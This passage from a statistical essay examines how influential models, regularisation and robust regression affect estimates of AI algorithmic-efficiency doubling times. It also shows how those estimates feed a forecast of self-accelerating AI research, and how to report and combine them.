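A prior is a less rigid version of this. The analyst specifies a likely value for b and a standard deviation, and the fit balances them against the data. In a linear regression with a normal prior, this is equivalent to adding one row to the dataset, with a 1 in the compute column, zeros for the intercept and date, and the likely value of b as its score. The row's weight is the variance of the score errors divided by the variance of the prior. The analyst can therefore list the prior in the deletion table and show the fit without it.

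Regularisation, which penalises large coefficients, can distort the estimates. The common ridge penalty adds λ × (b² + g²) to the sum of squared errors, which is equivalent to a prior that both coefficients are near zero. When date and compute are collinear, the penalty can determine how the gain is split between them. In the seven-model example, a λ of 2 shortens the doubling time from 7.2 months to 5.1, even though every score is correct. If the analyst measures dates in months instead of years, the same λ gives 3.7 months, because g becomes a smaller number and the penalty barely affects it. Standardising the variables removes the dependence on units but not the pull towards zero. Penalising the distance between b and an experimental value makes more sense.

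### Why robust regression offers limited protection

Robust regression reduces the effect of bad data points. The most common methods, M-estimators, do this by giving less weight to points with large residuals. But in the seven-model example, S and L had equal residuals even when only S had a wrong score, because high-leverage models pull the fit towards themselves. An M-estimator would therefore not give S less weight than L. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) calls high-leverage observations that break the pattern bad leverage points, and notes that they are often hard to detect with ordinary regression.

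*Robust estimation for semi-functional linear regression models* (2020) shows the same weakness in simulations of a more complicated kind of regression. High-leverage outliers harmed the slope estimates from M-estimators about as much as those from least squares. The slope estimates from MM-estimators, which start from a fit that can tolerate many bad points, hardly changed. MM-estimators also did well in the comparisons in *Robust Linear Regression* (2014).

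An estimator's breakdown point is roughly the smallest share of bad points that can push its estimate arbitrarily far. A high breakdown point doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a small share of bad points can still have a large effect, according to *Robust and sparse estimators for linear regression models* (2015).

These methods have a more basic problem with a time coefficient, because they look for a fit that suits most of the data, and on-trend models fit equally well however the gain is split between date and compute. Least trimmed squares, for example, ignores a chosen number of the largest squared residuals. If it drops one model from the seven-model dataset with the wrong score for S, it can drop either S or L and fit the other six perfectly, giving a doubling time of either 7.2 or 4.1 months. If it drops two, it can drop both S and L, which leaves no unique answer. With real data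 the software would still return a number, but noise in the on-trend models could determine it. *Econometric applications of high-breakdown robust regression techniques* (2017) gives a general warning that removing too many points may leave a regression that no longer describes the relationship the analyst wanted to estimate.

A second pair like S and L changes this. If only one of the four off-trend scores is wrong, the other three agree, so trimming one or two models gives the correct 7.2 months. Robust regression is therefore most useful after the analyst has found more off-trend models, preferably from different developers.

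## Reporting an estimate and using it in forecasts

A reader who sees only a doubling time and an interval can't tell whether two hundred models produced the estimate or three. A page of extra results would settle this, and most of them come from fits the analyst has already run:

1. A plot of training compute against release date that names the off-trend models. Readers who know the field will often spot a distilled model or a doubtful compute figure at once.

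2. The partial leverage of the top five models and of the top few families, along with the effective number of models. For groups, the summclust package by MacKinnon and colleagues prints an "effective number of clusters", which is the same quantity if the analyst sets the correlation within groups to zero.

3. The efficiency rate after removing each model, each paper and each family. MacKinnon and colleagues suggest switching to a plot or summary statistics when there are more than 10 or 12 groups. The analyst should still name the groups that cause the largest changes.

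4. The smallest set found whose removal moves the rate outside its stated interval.

5. The rate with and without any disputed models, and the reason for each dispute.

The size of the set in item 4 is hard to interpret without a benchmark. Broderick and colleagues show that removing the most influential share of the data moves an estimate by roughly the product of its standard error, the square root of the number of observations, and a factor that depends mainly on the share removed. If the influences of 200 models follow a normal distribution, moving the estimate by 1.96 standard errors takes about 15 removals, so a set of two or three is a warning sign.

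The analyst should also state which version of the data and code they used. According to Epoch AI's essay on software progress, Whitfill found a bug in the 2024 perplexity study's code, although it barely changed the numbers.

For the seven-model example with the score of S recorded as 4.4, the core of such a report is that S and L each have half of the partial leverage for time, and that the rate is 0.67 powers of ten a year with all the models, 0.50 without S, 0.88 without L, and undefined if both are removed.

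### Why the rate comes first

When progress is near zero, the doubling time jumps toward infinity, but the yearly rate just stays close to zero. Yearly rates are also easier to combine, because they can be added. Ho and colleagues add the rates for parameters and data, and the same method works for total growth in effective compute. If better methods double effective compute every 8.4 months and developers double physical compute every 6 months, the rates are 1.43 and 2 doublings a year. The total is 3.43 doublings a year, or one every 3.5 months.

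Averaging doubling times gives a different answer from averaging rates. Doubling times of 6 and 24 months average 15 months, but the corresponding rates average 1.25 doublings a year, or one doubling every 9.6 months.

Rounding a short doubling time can also change the rate enormously. The published perplexity study gives a range of 1.7 to 22.5 months across equations, which its abstract rounds to 2 to 22. Epoch AI's table of estimates lists the study at 3× a year with an interval of 1.5× to 64×, which matches the rounded months. The unrounded lower limit of 1.7 months would be 133× a year. (The table also labels the interval 95%, while the abstract labels it 90%.)

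An estimate in any form needs an explicit unit. A doubling time of 8.4 months is equivalent to a yearly increase of 1.43 doublings, 0.43 powers of ten, or 0.99 in natural logarithms, all of which mean 2.7× a year. Someone who reads "0.99 a year" as 99% growth would get 2×.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

A confidence interval describes how much the estimate would vary if the equation were right and the errors behaved as assumed. A wrong record for an influential model violates the assumption about the errors, and more data can then narrow the interval without making the estimate more accurate.

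Suppose an analyst adds 100 models to the seven-model example, spread evenly along the trend, with correct and noiseless scores. S is still recorded as 4.4 instead of 4. The estimated time coefficient stays at 0.60, but its ordinary standard error falls from 0.042 to 0.010. The 95% interval for the doubling time is now about 5.1 to 5.7 months, although the true value is 7.2. Removing S still gives an estimate of 7.2 months, and removing L still gives 4.1.

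A better standard error helps in this case. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the jackknife, which builds the standard error from the deletion results:

standard error = √((G − 1)/G × sum of (estimate without group − full estimate)²)

Here G is the number of groups. If each model is its own group, the standard error of the time coefficient is 0.14, about fourteen times the ordinary standard error. The interval for the doubling time then widens to roughly 2.6 to 13 months.

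The jackknife works here because S and L disagree. If someone had also recorded L as 1.6 instead of 2, the two errors would agree, and all 107 models would fit one equation perfectly. The standard error would be zero by any method, and removing any one model would still give the wrong estimate of 4.1 months. The same thing could happen with real data if uncounted distillation improves recent small models while badly balanced training weakens old large ones. No calculation on the dataset can reveal this, so the report also has to include the checks on individual records.

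High leverage can also make the intervals unreliable. MacKinnon and colleagues cite simulations, based on 1,309 regressions from 30 published papers, in which inference was much less reliable when one or two groups had high leverage.

### The perplexity estimate in a forecast of runaway progress

In October 2026, Tadepalli used the perplexity study's estimate to ask whether AI research could accelerate by itself with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. In Tadepalli's model, this requires AI systems to gain new research abilities quickly enough and to become efficient quickly enough at the research tasks they can already do.

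The efficiency condition compares two growth rates, both in natural logarithms per year. Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff (0.86) and calls the ratio the efficiency returns. The condition holds if this ratio exceeds 1.

The efficiency rate is a weighted average of four estimates. The estimate from the perplexity study is a doubling time of 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3), or 0.99 a year in natural log units. It comes from the preprint, although the corrected version had been out for almost two years. The last two columns below show the effect of removing an estimate from the average and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to one.

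| Source | Rate | Weight | Pooled rate without it | Efficiency returns without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference prices of open models | 1.17 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Language model pretraining (perplexity study) | 0.99 | 1/6 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 1.08 | 1.26 |
| Image classifiers | 0.92 | 1/6 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| All four | – | – | 0.92 | 1.07 |

The perplexity study has little effect on the central result. Replacing its doubling time of 8.4 months with the published 6.1 would raise its rate to 1.36, the pooled rate to 0.98 and the efficiency returns to 1.14. But the returns are so close to the threshold of 1 that even a study with a weight of one sixth can matter. A doubling time of 13 months, which is inside the preprint's interval, would lower the returns to the threshold.

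The study also affects the spread of the pooled rate. Tadepalli bases each source's standard deviation on its interval. The scale-independent estimate has no interval, so Tadepalli gives it the preprint's standard deviation. Using the published version's 95% interval (2.4 to 14.8 months) for both estimates would raise the standard deviation of the pooled rate from 0.40 to 0.46 on a log scale. The efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws in Tadepalli's simulations, and would hold in about 61% with the published estimate and interval.

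Both conditions hold in 49% of draws. Tadepalli does not treat this as the probability of runaway progress, and describes the data as individually weak and somewhat cobbled together.

The inference-price estimate matters far more than the perplexity study. It supplies almost two thirds of the pooled rate, and without it the efficiency returns fall well below 1. Tadepalli says it comes from "a sliver of open models over a short time period", so it's the first place to look for influential models. We would probably learn more about the 49% from a deletion table for that estimate than from another revision of the perplexity study.

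The low estimate of 0.09, from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also matters. It covers only gains that are the same at every scale, so it leaves out the whole benefit of moving to transformers, including the part that developers would get at constant compute. Replacing it with Gundlach's figure for progress at constant compute (1.58× a year, or 0.46 in these units) would raise the pooled rate to 0.98.

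### How differences compound

Tadepalli's model depends on the yearly rate itself, so moderate errors in the rate have moderate effects. A forecast of the compute a given capability will need several years from now is much more sensitive to such errors. The lowest and highest doubling times below are the limits of the preprint's 95% interval.

| Doubling time | Gain in one year | Gain in three years | Gain in five years |
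|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3 months | 1.8× | 5.7× | 18× |
| 8.4 months | 2.7× | 20× | 140× |
| 6.1 months | 3.9× | 60× | 910× |
| 4.5 months | 6.3× | 256× | 10,000× |

The data corrections between the two versions of the perplexity study triple the projected gain after three years. They also shorten the projected time until developers need only a hundredth of today's compute for the same capability, from about 56 months to about 41, which matters for a rule with a compute threshold.

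Long projections are doubtful even if the rate is right on average. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10× a year would imply a roughly million-fold gain in efficiency between them. In Epoch AI's essay, the author finds a gain that large hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' designs are. Ho and colleagues also warn that their results are not compelling evidence that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one.

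### Choosing the rate and its spread

A forecaster should start from the quantity the forecast requires. Tadepalli needs the efficiency of running AI systems, because that determines how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. However, Tadepalli gives half of the weight in the pooled rate to estimates of training efficiency. Running and training efficiency can move in opposite directions, as they do when developers overtrain small models to make them cheaper to run.

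The gain from algorithmic progress also depends on the scale of training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that the total gain at 10^16 FLOP could be only about 20×, compared with thousands at the largest budgets of 2023. A forecast that holds compute constant shouldn't use an unadjusted rate from a period when developers were scaling up quickly.

The perplexity study also covers only pretraining. Epoch AI's essay includes later stages of training in its best guess of 10× a year, which has an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Using 10× instead of 3× would raise estimates of the returns to AI research about 2.1-fold, not several-fold as the essay suggests, because those returns are proportional to the logarithm of the yearly multiple.

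If an estimate depends heavily on a few models, a forecast should give it a wider distribution than the published interval implies. One rough approach is to take the jackknife standard error over model families and use a t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the effective number of families. With an effective number of six, the 95% interval is 31% wider than it would be under a normal distribution. This accounts for the small number of families, but not for an error they all share.

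When a model's record is disputed, the forecast should use the estimates both with and without that model. Suppose the rate is 0.50 powers of ten a year without the model and 0.88 with it, and the forecaster thinks the record is equally likely to be right or wrong. Half of the simulations should then use 0.50 and the other half 0.88, each with its own uncertainty. Using the average of 0.69 in every simulation would concentrate the forecast on a value that neither possibility supports.

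The same applies when sources disagree. Tadepalli's pooled distribution has a 95% range of 0.42 to 2.02, so it assigns almost no probability to the 0.09 that one of the four sources reports. Drawing from the four sources separately, in proportion to their weights, would include that value. The efficiency condition would still hold in about 57% of those draws, because the other three distributions have more of their weight above the threshold.

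### Estimates that share models

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar halving times (8, 6 and 7½ months), but their agreement is weak evidence for any one of them. The 6-month figure is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the other two measure different things, the compute needed for training and the cost of running open models.

Epoch AI's essay makes a better version of the argument. Several approaches give estimates of gains of several times a year, and its author doubts that this is a coincidence. But different approaches can depend on the same models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is the large early model on one of Scher's lines, and is presumably also the largest of the Llama 3.1 models that Ho and colleagues used for their compute coefficient in 2025. If its recorded compute were too high, Scher's line would be too steep and the compute coefficient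 too low, and both errors would make progress look faster.

Forecasters can use deletion tables to measure this overlap. For each model that two estimates share, they multiply the change in one rate when the model is removed by the change in the other. The sum of these products approximates the covariance of the two estimates. Suppose removing one shared model lowers both rates by 0.3, and the models that aren't shared contribute a standard error of 0.2 to each. The correlation is then 0.09/0.13, or about 0.7. Averaging the two estimates reduces the standard error by only 8%, compared with 29% if they were independent.

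Tadepalli avoids overconfidence of this kind by averaging the standard deviations of the four sources, which amounts to assuming that their errors are perfectly correlated. Treating the errors as independent would have reduced the pooled standard deviation from 0.40 to 0.25. Perfect correlation is probably too pessimistic, because the sources use largely different data. However, the perplexity and image-classifier studies share a method and two researchers, and Whitfill's selection problem could affect both. A forecaster without deletion tables should lean towards the larger standard deviation.
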